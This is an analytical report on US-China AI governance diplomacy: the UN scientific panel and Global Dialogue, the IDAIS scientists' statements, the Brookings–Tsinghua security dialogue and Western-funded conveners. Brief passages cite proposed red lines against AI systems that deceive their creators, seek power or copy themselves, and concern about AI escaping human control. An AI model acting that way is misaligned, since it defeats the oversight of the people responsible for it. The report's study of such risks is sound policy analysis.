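The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, and no country asked for a vote. The Panel's 40 members assess the evidence on AI without recommending policies, much as the UN's climate panel does. They serve in a personal capacity, and two are American and two are Chinese.

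The Assembly voted on the Panel's list of members in February 2026. China and 116 other countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Panel already existed by then, although Global Times' *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026) describes this as the vote that established it. The American representatives said that the UN should not dictate AI governance and that Washington would work with like-minded countries instead, though many of those countries had just voted for the list.

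The Panel wrote its first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew on it when he opened the Global Dialogue in July, warning that AI is developing faster than institutions can adapt, that a few companies and countries control most of it, and that it can produce lies as persuasive as the truth.

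The Panel could serve the same purpose as the neutral analysts in the experiment with the Californian pedestrians. A Chinese official might accept a warning about AI agents more readily from 40 independent scientists than from the White House. But this requires both governments to think the Panel is neutral, and the United States voted against its membership.

The presentation in Geneva probably did not reassure American sceptics. Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, presented one of the chapters. He said that measurement was falling behind the technology and that AI that acts on its own was not monitored enough. He also cited China's cooperation with the UN as an example of helping developing countries. The example may be fair, but an American who already suspected the Panel of favouring Beijing would have noticed it.

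### The Global Dialogue in July 2026

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, ran the secretariat. Switzerland hosted the meeting and had organised a preparatory consultation with the ITU, according to *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

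CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the chairs' figures for the Dialogue as more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The EU's count, in EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), was more than 4,200 people from over 170 countries. Most governments had three minutes to speak before the organisers switched off the microphone. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian chair, said the aim was to understand differences, not to eliminate them. Guterres said the Dialogue covered only civilian AI, which ruled out some of the subjects that most worry American and Chinese experts.

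China sent its minister of industry and information technology, Li Lecheng, who spoke on the first morning. He said China had always supported the UN as the "primary channel" for governing AI, and that all countries had an equal right to develop it. He praised Chinese open models for lowering costs and invited the delegates to Shanghai later that month. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, added that countries should be able to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides."

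The American representative spoke on the second afternoon. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, names her as Katie Strickland and gives her post only as "high-level representative". These transcripts garble many names, including Li's, so hers may be wrong too. She said that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was "the only AI security approach agile enough" to keep up with the technology. She also said she hoped partner countries would adopt American AI, from the chips to the applications, and was inviting others to join the United States when her time ran out.

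Neither Li nor the American speaker named the other's country or said much about what the two governments might do together. Both offered AI to the rest of the audience, Li through open models and training, and the American through exports.

The complaint about American restrictions came up anyway. Zambia's ambassador spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which China helped found and Li promised to make full use of. She urged countries not to apply "unilateral economic measures not in accordance with international law," a phrase that Chinese diplomats would probably apply to the chip controls. She also asked them to share tools for assessing risk and data from safety tests. At the UN, China can make its complaint as part of a large group, which is harder in bilateral talks.

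The chairs afterwards published a summary that governments had not negotiated. Its main themes were access to AI, human rights, child protection and help for developing countries. According to Brookings, governments had ranked building countries' AI capacity first in the consultations beforehand, while nearly every other group had ranked safety first. The governments' priority is understandable, since most UN members have no frontier AI developers. A meeting about spreading AI more widely also gives China little reason to see it as an attempt at containment.

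### China's main channel and America's objection

Chinese officials had taken this position well before the Dialogue. When the UN launched it in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called the new bodies "important platforms" and a significant step forward (Ma, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). He also asked that all countries participate, make decisions and benefit equally (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025).

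At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, also rejected central control of AI by international bodies. In New Delhi the following February he said, "we totally reject global governance of AI," according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a day later, so he evidently did not count voluntary declarations as global governance.

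He returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. *"US totally rejects" any attempt to control "superintelligence"* (News, 2026) reports that he dismissed any "globalist scheme of control" and said dialogue at the UN must not drift towards governance. He saw no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with new global structures.

The next day, Trump received Xi at the White House and the two governments launched their own AI dialogue. The administration was willing to discuss AI risks with China but did not want to do so in an institution where 191 other countries also had a say.

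Each side has an unflattering explanation for the other's position. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees the UN as a chance to weaken American leadership in AI and win friends, especially while the United States is withdrawing. Global Times says Washington prefers small groups it can dominate. Both are plausible. China has many partners among the developing countries in the General Assembly, where every country has one vote. The United States has more influence over its allies and over companies that need its chips.

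Kratsios seems to think that UN rules would hold back the country that is ahead. This American fear is nearly the reverse of the containment suspicion, which is that rules would hold back the country that is behind.

The two fears are not equally pressing, however. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, whereas the General Assembly can only make recommendations and the United States has a veto in the Security Council. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said in Geneva that binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. If he is right, Kratsios was objecting to something unlikely to happen soon, though he might answer that he was trying to keep it unlikely.

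### The two resolutions of 2024

The UN was less divisive under Biden. On 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July, it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, again without a vote, and the United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors. The difficult talks in Geneva took place between these two dates.

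| Date | Step at the UN | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Led | Co-sponsored |
| July 2024 | Resolution on AI capacity-building | Co-sponsored | Led |
| August 2025 | Creation of the Panel and the Dialogue | Did not call a vote | Praised the result |
| February 2026 | Vote on the Panel's members | Against | In favour |
| July 2026 | Global Dialogue, Geneva | Unnamed rank; promoted American AI | Minister; called the UN the primary channel |

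The resolutions are a mild counterexample to reactive devaluation, because each government co-sponsored a text that the other had drafted. The UN's procedures may have helped, since a draft with more than 100 co-sponsors no longer looks like one rival's proposal, and a government that stays out has to explain itself to all the others. But neither resolution was binding or covered military AI, and neither required anyone to change a chip rule or a frontier model. Both governments also signed general texts at Bletchley and New Delhi, at summits that the UN did not run.

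American co-sponsorship of China's resolution did not end the two countries' argument over containment. On the day the General Assembly adopted the resolution, reporters asked China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, about American plans to limit investment in Chinese AI. Fu was glad to have American support for the resolution, but he said that China firmly opposed such measures.

American policy towards the UN changed with the president, without any change in the institution or its voting rules, and a later administration could change it back. Even Trump has not completely ruled out a role for the UN. In September 2025 he told the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members meet in Geneva, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

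### Less suspicion, or suspicion in Washington?

The United States and China both attended the Global Dialogue, as did most of the world, but there is no public sign that they held separate talks on AI risk there. Participants in a Brookings discussion that July doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the two countries first cooperated on specific issues. The two governments did make some progress in September, at a bank in Manhattan and at the White House rather than at the UN.

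The UN differs from other conveners most in who attends. It has to invite both powers to the whole meeting, so nobody could exclude China from a session as Britain did at Bletchley. But it cannot make governments send senior officials. China sent a minister to the Dialogue and the United States apparently did not, whereas Bessent led the American side in the New York talks. The Panel did bring American and Chinese scientists together to write a report, which may be the more useful result.

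The 2024 resolutions are the best evidence that the UN can help the United States and China agree, but the Panel vote suggests that it can't when one of them objects to the UN itself. Switzerland wasn't responsible for either outcome, because both decisions were made in New York.

Chinese officials seem more comfortable at the UN, but this may be partly because it gives them allies against Washington, and does not mean that they trust the Americans more there. Two weeks after the Dialogue, China submitted a position paper on cyberspace to another UN body. Tao and Sun (2026) reported it for Global Times in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, under a subheading in which an expert accused the United States of weaponising AI.

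The July commentary in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that criticised the American vote also suggested that the two countries notify each other of major AI incidents and exchange methods for testing frontier models. The United States itself proposed incident notification in September. At least some people in Beijing therefore found the idea acceptable before it became an American proposal, and it did not have to come from the UN.

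On this evidence, putting the UN in charge has raised suspicion in Washington more than it has reduced it in Beijing. The effect depends heavily on who is US president, and it doesn't extend to Switzerland, where Trump's negotiators held talks without complaint in 2025.

The second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will offer an unusually good comparison with the first, because it has the same convener and mandate but meets on American soil. A 1947 agreement obliges the United States to admit people whom the UN invites, but the United States refused visas to Palestinian officials in 2025. If Chinese scientists who came to Geneva cannot get to New York, or if Beijing sends a more junior delegation, the venue will be a likely reason. Switzerland's own summit opens a few weeks later, so China will also have to decide how it views a neutral country that sets the agenda. There may be no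 third Dialogue to compare, since the General Assembly has so far authorised no session after the one in New York.

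## Dialogues led jointly by Chinese and Western figures

Co-convening means that Chinese and Western leaders run a dialogue together, wherever it meets. Suppose an American institute wants to discuss tests for dangerous AI models. If it writes the agenda alone, the Chinese scientists who come are still its guests, even if the meeting is in Geneva. If a Chinese professor writes the agenda with the Americans, the professor can strike out a proposal that would bind only China, add a subject the Americans had left out, and decide whom to invite from Beijing. The American co-leader has the same powers, so neither controls the agenda alone.

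Each co-leader can also vouch for the meeting at home. In Kydd's 2006 model, an assurance that the other side will keep its word has to come from someone who would mind if either side were cheated, and such people are hard to find. A Chinese and an American co-leader can divide the job, because each needs to convince only listeners from their own country, who have little reason to think that a colleague wants that country exploited.

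But people can only vouch for what they know. After years of meetings, a professor at Tsinghua may be sure that the American participants are sincere, but their sincerity reveals very little about the US Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules. Co-convening could therefore make Chinese participants less suspicious of a meeting without making them less suspicious of the US government.

### Who runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety

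The computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. Yao, a dean at Tsinghua, and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu and founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

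Chinese involvement in IDAIS lies more in its leadership and participants than in its secretariat or funding. FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, organised the first meeting with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and a British foundation, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had worked on that meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The forum left FAR.AI in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two American grants for the series.

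Each meeting ends with a statement. At the most recent meeting, in London, the scientists and governance experts drafted and signed the statement over three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Somebody presumably brings a first draft, and that person has a good deal of influence. Heide led a delegation to Yao's college in March 2026, a month before the London meeting, so the Chinese side had at least one chance to shape the agenda.

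The Chinese founders also publicise the results. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, reported the Venice statement on its website within two weeks, in *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). A Chinese official would probably find it harder to ignore a document that Yao and Zhang had signed and Tsinghua had published than one from an American nonprofit.

### One set of founders, five places

IDAIS has met in five places under largely the same leadership, which makes it one of the better available ways to compare venues. The comparison is rough because the local partner, subject and date also changed each time.

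| Meeting | Local partner | Officials and former leaders reported | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Ditchley Foundation | None | Coordinated research and policy on extreme risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Senior Chinese officials | "Red lines" that no developer should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | A former president of Ireland, among others | Ways to enforce the red lines |
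| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Senior Chinese officials | Safeguards against AI systems that deceive people |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | None | Defences against cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The location affected which officials came. In Beijing, the scientists spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and they met both groups in Shanghai too. In Venice, they presented their statement to former Irish president Mary Robinson and other policy experts. None of the five meetings was in the United States, and no serving American official appears in the published accounts of them.

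The Chinese officials' view of the scientists' proposals is less clear. The officials "expressed enthusiasm" in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI's announcement. But FAR.AI was then the Safe AI Forum's parent organisation, and it did not name the officials. They were also likely to be polite to a delegation of famous scientists, whatever they thought of the proposals.

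About 20 people signed the first statement, including four from mainland China. The Beijing statement had 25 signatories, 13 of them from mainland China, and the Venice statement had 33, including 12 from mainland China. The number of Chinese signatories barely fell when the meeting moved from Beijing to Italy, but their backgrounds changed. In Beijing, they included ByteDance's head of research and the chief executives of two AI companies, Zhipu AI and RealAI. In Venice, Zhipu's chief scientist was the only signatory from a major Chinese AI company. Sam Bowman of Anthropic also signed the Venice statement, becoming the first signatory from a leading American developer.

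Executives may be easier to recruit in the city where they work. But the local partner that year, the Beijing Academy of AI, knows these companies well, which may have mattered as much as the location.

There is no sign that a neutral venue produced a stronger statement. Strictly speaking, IDAIS has never met on neutral ground, since Britain and Italy are NATO allies of the United States. The scientists proposed their broadest prohibitions in Beijing and their most detailed means of enforcement in Venice six months later. In London they were more specific still, but on a narrower subject. Each meeting could build on the earlier ones, which explains part of this progression regardless of venue.

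### The Beijing red lines

In March 2024, the scientists called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. They also wanted to prohibit systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Silicon UK quoted them as writing that AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

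This demanding list would restrict what companies may build as well as what they may release. But it gives a country that is behind less reason to suspect containment than a pause would, because a red line is a fixed limit further ahead and does not freeze the current gap. If the leading country reaches the line in two years and has to stop, a country one year behind can reach it a year later, closing the gap. On this reasoning, an American might have more reason to object than a Chinese scientist, at least while the United States leads.

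In Venice, the group proposed early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability that suggest a model is close to crossing a red line. A developer whose model passed one would have to give its own government a "safety case", a documented argument that the system is unlikely to do harm. Independent auditors would check the safety case. Gardels quotes these proposals in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* and compares the group with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons.

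Two of the Venice proposals could easily have looked like containment if they had come from Washington. The scientists suggested that countries might require compliance with global standards for access to their markets. They also mentioned mechanisms on AI chips as one way to eventually verify what developers were doing. Yao, Zhang and ten others from China signed the statement, which fits the experiments on reactive devaluation. But nobody tested how similar Chinese scientists would respond to the same text under an American official's name, and these 12 might have supported the ideas whoever proposed them.

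Zhang said in Venice that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements when writing their policies and regulations, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). He is well placed to know, but he is also a founder of the series and gave no example of a rule that had changed.

### The London statement on misuse

By April 2026 the group had turned to a more immediate danger. The London statement is mostly about people using AI to attack others, and mentions AI escaping human control only in its closing paragraphs. The signatories expected that within a year, people with very limited resources would have some cyberattack capabilities once limited to states. They thought some damage was now likely and that biological misuse was "not far behind". The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*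 (2026).

Under the signatories' main proposal on cyberattacks, governments and developers would agree on a level of hacking ability that counts as dangerous. A model that reached that level would have to undergo tests before release, and its developer might have to delay the release. Cyber defenders would get the model early so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers could use the model. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" to back this because they did not think voluntary promises were enough.

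For biology, they wanted companies that make custom DNA and other genetic material to check every order for dangerous sequences. They also asked AI developers to remove the most hazardous biological information from training data. They considered this especially useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after its release. Yao and Zhang endorsed this measure even though, like the Singapore proposals on open models, it might affect Chinese companies more than American ones.

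Other features of the statement would have made it easier for Chinese participants to accept. The culprits it describes are terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, so neither government has to defend itself. The signatories gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination, treating them as equals. They also asked the leading AI countries to develop "domestic capacity" to test models, so no American inspector would need to visit a Chinese laboratory. The statement does not mention export controls.

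The two language versions define non-state actors differently, which could matter. The English text defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The official Chinese translation defines them as actors without government authorisation. If a ministry hired a private company to break into a foreign hospital's computers, the company would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. There is no sign that anybody intended the difference. Haste is a more likely explanation, since the translation also changes "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

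### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue between Brookings and Xiao Qian's centre at Tsinghua is narrower than IDAIS and much more private. It deals with AI and national security, including military use, and its members are mostly security experts. Xiao recalled in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the dialogue began in July 2019, when Brookings approached Fu Ying, the centre's chair, at a forum the centre hosted.

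Fu was a former vice foreign minister and had chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. Her American counterpart was John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan and was then president of Brookings, according to Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, later took over the American side. Fu was unusually well placed to vouch for such a meeting to the Chinese foreign ministry, as Allen and Kahl were to the Pentagon.

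Xiao and Zhu (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the two institutions agree on the venues, topics, format and participants. They held the first round in Beijing and later in-person rounds in third countries. The speakers were unofficial, but the institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, so both governments could follow what was said.

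According to Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, the teams published nothing for the first few years and left time for dinners and private conversations. Before the early rounds, they exchanged memos on subjects such as how military AI can fail. Meserole thought those memos were among the most useful things they did. If American officials believe that China doesn't understand how AI systems fail, they may assume that China will rush unsafe weapons into service, and cut corners themselves to keep up. A Chinese memo that describes the failures accurately weakens that assumption, and an American memo can do the same in Beijing.

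The two sides also discussed hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at the Hoover Institution, wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The Americans and the Chinese took turns proposing scenarios, and she said their choices revealed what each side feared. At some in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

### The glossary

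The main product of the dialogue is a glossary of AI terms, which the teams published in August 2024. They were encouraged by a glossary of nuclear terms that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

Participants describe the result differently. Xiao and Zhu reported "consensus on 25 terms", although the teams still disagreed about how to separate autonomy from intelligence. Brookings said that for the first six terms, the teams compared their governments' existing definitions instead of writing shared ones. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* calls the products "parallel glossaries". The teams may therefore have agreed on what each side meant by a term without either side changing its definition.

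That falls short of a common definition, but it may be more useful to an official. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on the glossary, gave "meaningful human control" as an example. If an American negotiator knows that a Chinese counterpart uses the phrase differently, neither will assume that using the same words means they have made the same commitment. The oral agreement on military AI that the presidents reached in Shenzhen left room for this kind of misunderstanding, since nobody had defined a "major" military action.

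### Interest or trust?

When Edelman said the dialogue rests on mutual interest, he was referring to the two governments, which he said do not trust each other on these issues. Hass agreed and said progress had been "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances.

By June 2026 the teams had held 14 rounds in less than seven years, or about two a year, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Relations between the governments were often very poor in those years. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended official talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change, as Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The AI dialogue continued, which suggests that it didn't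 depend on trust between the governments. But its unofficial status also protected it, because Beijing had less to gain by cancelling a meeting of professors.

Participants report trusting one another. Meserole spoke of a "high trust environment", and Xiao said the teams had built mutual understanding and trust among the experts. This doesn't contradict Edelman, because members can trust one another personally while their governments distrust each other. The dialogue probably needs both personal trust and the common interest.

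Despite this personal trust, the quarrel over technology has affected the dialogue. Xiao said in January 2025 that new sanctions had made the meetings more difficult and that political tension had limited what they achieved. Further US restrictions are presumably a little embarrassing for a co-leader who has praised the Americans to colleagues in Beijing.

### Did the dialogue help to produce the Lima statement?

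Participants often cite Biden and Xi's statement in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said in January 2025 that participants in the Track 2 talks had come to agree on this aim, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. He did not explicitly say that the talks had caused the endorsement. At the same event, Andrew Forrest, the Australian businessman whose foundation helps to fund the dialogue, attributed the progress to the glossary.

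The timing fits Kahl's account, since Brookings published its description of the two teams' common understanding on 5 April 2024, seven months before Lima. The wording is also close. The experts had written that humans must maintain control over the "final decision to use nuclear weapons", and the presidents affirmed human control over "the decision". The idea could have reached both governments through the summary reports and official observers.

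There are other explanations. Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop that a separate Track 2 group, which met in Thailand in May 2024, was also concerned with AI in nuclear command. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes that the two governments worked on nuclear command and control themselves in 2024. The United States had already promised human control in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so American officials did not need to get the idea from the dialogue.

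China's position changed in Lima. China made the statement there for the first time, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), after months of resistance, according to GZERO's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). If both reports are right, Beijing kept resisting for some time after Fu's team had agreed to the principle. In September it also declined the broader commitment on nuclear weapons in Seoul. The experts' agreement was evidently not enough to persuade the government, though it may have shown Chinese officials that the principle was harmless and given them wording they could accept.

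A Chinese or American official who prepared the Lima meeting could settle the question by saying where the sentence came from, but none is known to have done so. The dialogue probably helped a little. It is much less likely to have been decisive, because the timing suggests that the presidents' last meeting before Biden left office finally produced the agreement.

The Tsinghua team would like to repeat the process. Sun Chenghao, one of its members, proposes extending the principle from nuclear weapons to other strategic weapons, and says Track 2 talks could begin defining them. If the governments later adopted a definition the teams had already published, this would be better evidence of influence than the Lima sentence, since two groups are less likely to arrive at the same technical definition independently.

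### Can the co-leaders speak freely, and for whom?

The most obvious objection to co-convening is that the Chinese co-leaders are close to the state. Fu spent her career working for it, and Yao and Zhang work at a leading state university. They may be unable to say what they think, or may use the meetings to repeat official positions to influential foreigners. Schneider noted that the US had published its policies on military AI while the dialogue's participants were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. Chinese experts have to be careful about what they say when they have no public policy to cite.

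The Chinese participants' closeness to the state also makes them useful. A Chinese critic in exile could speak freely, but no ministry in Beijing would read the report. The participants do not all say the same things. At the Brookings event in January 2025, Lu Chuanying, a member of the Tsinghua team, said he did not think current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence. Later in the discussion, Xiao said that Chinese experts were still debating this, and that some scientists strongly believed AI was heading in that direction. In an apparently unscripted remark, and possibly as a joke, a Chinese official in the other Track 2 group once suggested that a 75% safety level would be enough and described the harm from an accident as "one dead American".

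The Western co-leaders, by contrast, may represent only themselves. Kahl served under Biden, so his influence in the Pentagon presumably fell when Trump returned to office, and Bengio is Canadian. A Chinese participant who makes a concession to either of them gets nothing from the US government in return. Schneider said nobody in the Brookings dialogue could speak directly for either country's military.

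Edelman accepts this and thinks it is part of the value, because experts can try out an idea and both governments can deny any involvement. He also told Brookings that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, so they depend on outsiders to do some of the thinking. This is a good answer if the purpose is to produce ideas, but it does not help a Chinese participant who wants to know whether Washington will relax its chip controls.

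### The same few people

A further objection is that the same small group of people keeps meeting. Fu led the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue and also signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Robert Trager of Oxford signed in Beijing and Venice, and his institute co-hosted the London meeting. Several people on the Singapore Consensus committee lead other dialogues too. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, counts 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West, but they must involve far fewer people than 12 separate guest lists would suggest.

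People who agree to found a dialogue on extreme risks already believe in those risks, so their joint statements may reflect their choice of participants more than the views of Chinese scientists generally. Lu expressed doubts about general intelligence less than a year after the group in Beijing warned of existential danger, and both views came from well-connected Chinese experts.

Kimmel found a similar gap on the Western side. In 2026 Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety, to rate 12 possible subjects for official talks. Both groups thought the subjects were valuable. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two of them, nuclear risk and using AI to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly all of them. The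 sample of thirteen, mostly Kimmel's own contacts, is far too small to measure the difference, but the result is what one would expect if Track 2 participants, who are on friendly terms with one another, overestimate what their governments will accept.

Inviting the same people back has benefits, however. Meserole said that the relationships the teams had formed in person helped them carry on when the pandemic forced them online. The group also changes somewhat. Dong joined the Brookings dialogue in 2023, and Xiao said that her centre draws on a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, many of whom do not attend every round. A dialogue could go further and reserve some places for sceptics, such as an official who handles export controls, but this would probably make the meetings less pleasant and the statements weaker.

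### What the places added

Joint leadership explains better than venue why these meetings happened. The Brookings dialogue began in Beijing, moved to Munich and then went online. More than 20 people took part in its fifth round, held by video in October 2021, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V*. Because the dialogue could continue without any venue, it did not depend on a neutral one, although Xiao still considers third countries essential for frank discussion in person. IDAIS likewise continued whether its founders met in China or Europe.

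The venue most clearly affected attendance. Senior Chinese officials met the IDAIS scientists in Beijing and Shanghai, but there is no record that they travelled to Venice or London to do so. A neutral city may therefore be a disadvantage for a convener who wants to reach the Chinese government.

There is little evidence that the venue affected what the participants agreed on. Chinese scientists signed demanding texts in Beijing and in two NATO countries. The Brookings teams did some of their work, including the glossary, between meetings, so the venue could not have affected it.

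Some beliefs seem to have changed. If Meserole is right about the memos, each team learned that the other understood how military AI could fail. This gave each side less reason to worry about the other's competence, but not about its motives. Xiao is perhaps the best witness on motives, because she has been in the dialogue since the beginning. In 2026, after 14 rounds, she wrote that many experts on both sides had the same concerns about AI. In the same essay, she asked Washington to stop viewing every part of AI governance through "the framework of technological containment".

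## Western-funded nonprofit conveners and how Chinese participants see them

Western philanthropies pay for the AI dialogue between Tsinghua and Brookings, though Tsinghua helps decide who attends and what they discuss. Western money also pays for other dialogues on AI risk. A Chinese participant who has no complaint about the agenda may still wonder what a foreign foundation hopes to gain.

### How a nonprofit sets up a dialogue

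A convener usually needs to find a funder first. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers to look for non-partisan funders, so that nobody thinks the meeting favours the United States or China. Fynn Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, where he has had the chance to apply this advice.

A Western convener needs a Chinese partner, typically a university institute or a think tank. The partner suggests speakers, deals with Chinese officials, and can help participants get permission to come. A professor at a Chinese state university usually needs the university's approval for a work trip abroad, and has to tell it who is inviting and who is paying. If the university distrusts the convener, it can withhold approval, and the convener may hear only that the professor is busy, so there would be almost no public evidence of the distrust.

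Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people who will engage constructively, including some from third countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers. This probably improves the discussion, but it also gives the convener considerable influence over the conclusions. A Chinese official who reads a joint statement could fairly ask who chose the signatories.

Most conveners keep the discussion confidential. Under the Chatham House rule, participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Some conveners also withhold all or part of the guest list. Secrecy protects Chinese scientists who depart from the official line and Americans who might get into trouble for attending. But it also makes a foreign-funded meeting look worse to outsiders.

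After unofficial talks, participants report to officials. Xiao Qian and her colleague Zhu Rongsheng see this as one of the main purposes of the talks, which they say can provide "information and intellectual support for policymaking" (Xiao and Zhu). But a report that helps one government may look like intelligence gathering to the other. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that joint research on AI governance rarely reaches policymakers, and proposes to change this through technical standards, structured briefings and government jobs for researchers. Each would bring foreign-funded work closer to the state, giving officials more reason to ask who paid for it.

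### The 2017 law on foreign NGOs

China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations (NGOs) took effect on 1 January 2017. It covers foundations, charities and think tanks from outside the mainland, and puts the police in charge of them. To open a permanent office, a foreign group must find an approved Chinese body willing to supervise its work, then register the office with the police.

A group that only wants to hold a conference can file it as a "temporary activity". This requires a Chinese partner, such as a government body, a public university or a registered social organisation. The partner obtains any approvals it needs and notifies the police at least 15 days beforehand. The foreign group's money for the event must pass through the partner's bank account.

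China's law on foreign NGOs forbids them to endanger national security or to carry out or fund "political activities", which it does not define. A workshop on detecting deception in AI models is clearly about science, but one on what Beijing should require of Chinese AI companies is harder to classify, and a cautious partner might decline to host it. The law exempts exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities and scientific institutes, which follow other rules. Berkeley and Tsinghua might therefore be able to hold a workshop in Beijing without going through the police, while a nonprofit that invited the same professors could not.

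The law applies only to activities in mainland China, so nobody has to file a meeting in Geneva with the Chinese police. This advantage of meeting in a third country matters more to nonprofits than to governments. It is limited, though, because Chinese participants still need permission to travel, and a foreign grant for preparatory work in Beijing could come under the law.

Putting the police in charge suggests that the government sees foreign NGOs partly as a security problem. But it has not shut them out. The Ford Foundation and the Gates Foundation registered offices under the law, and the Safe AI Forum has held meetings in Beijing and Shanghai with Chinese partners.

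### Five conveners and their money

| Convener | Talks with Chinese participants | Main Chinese institution | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh Group | Geneva, July and October 2023 | Tsinghua University | Unclear |
| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Two-year consultation with Americans; four meetings with Europeans, 2024–2025 | Tsinghua's security centre, for the European series | Partly European governments |
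| Simon Institute | Side event in Geneva, July 2026 | Tsinghua's AI governance institute | Unclear for this event |
| Safe AI Forum | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Changes with the venue | Open Philanthropy, Packard Foundation |
| Concordia AI | Forums in China and Singapore; Track 2 dialogues | Is itself in Beijing | Unclear |

The Shaikh Group is a private mediation organisation with experience in conflict diplomacy, according to DailyAI. Its two Geneva meetings brought people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere together with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024. White House, British and Chinese officials had been told in advance, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which relays the Financial Times report.

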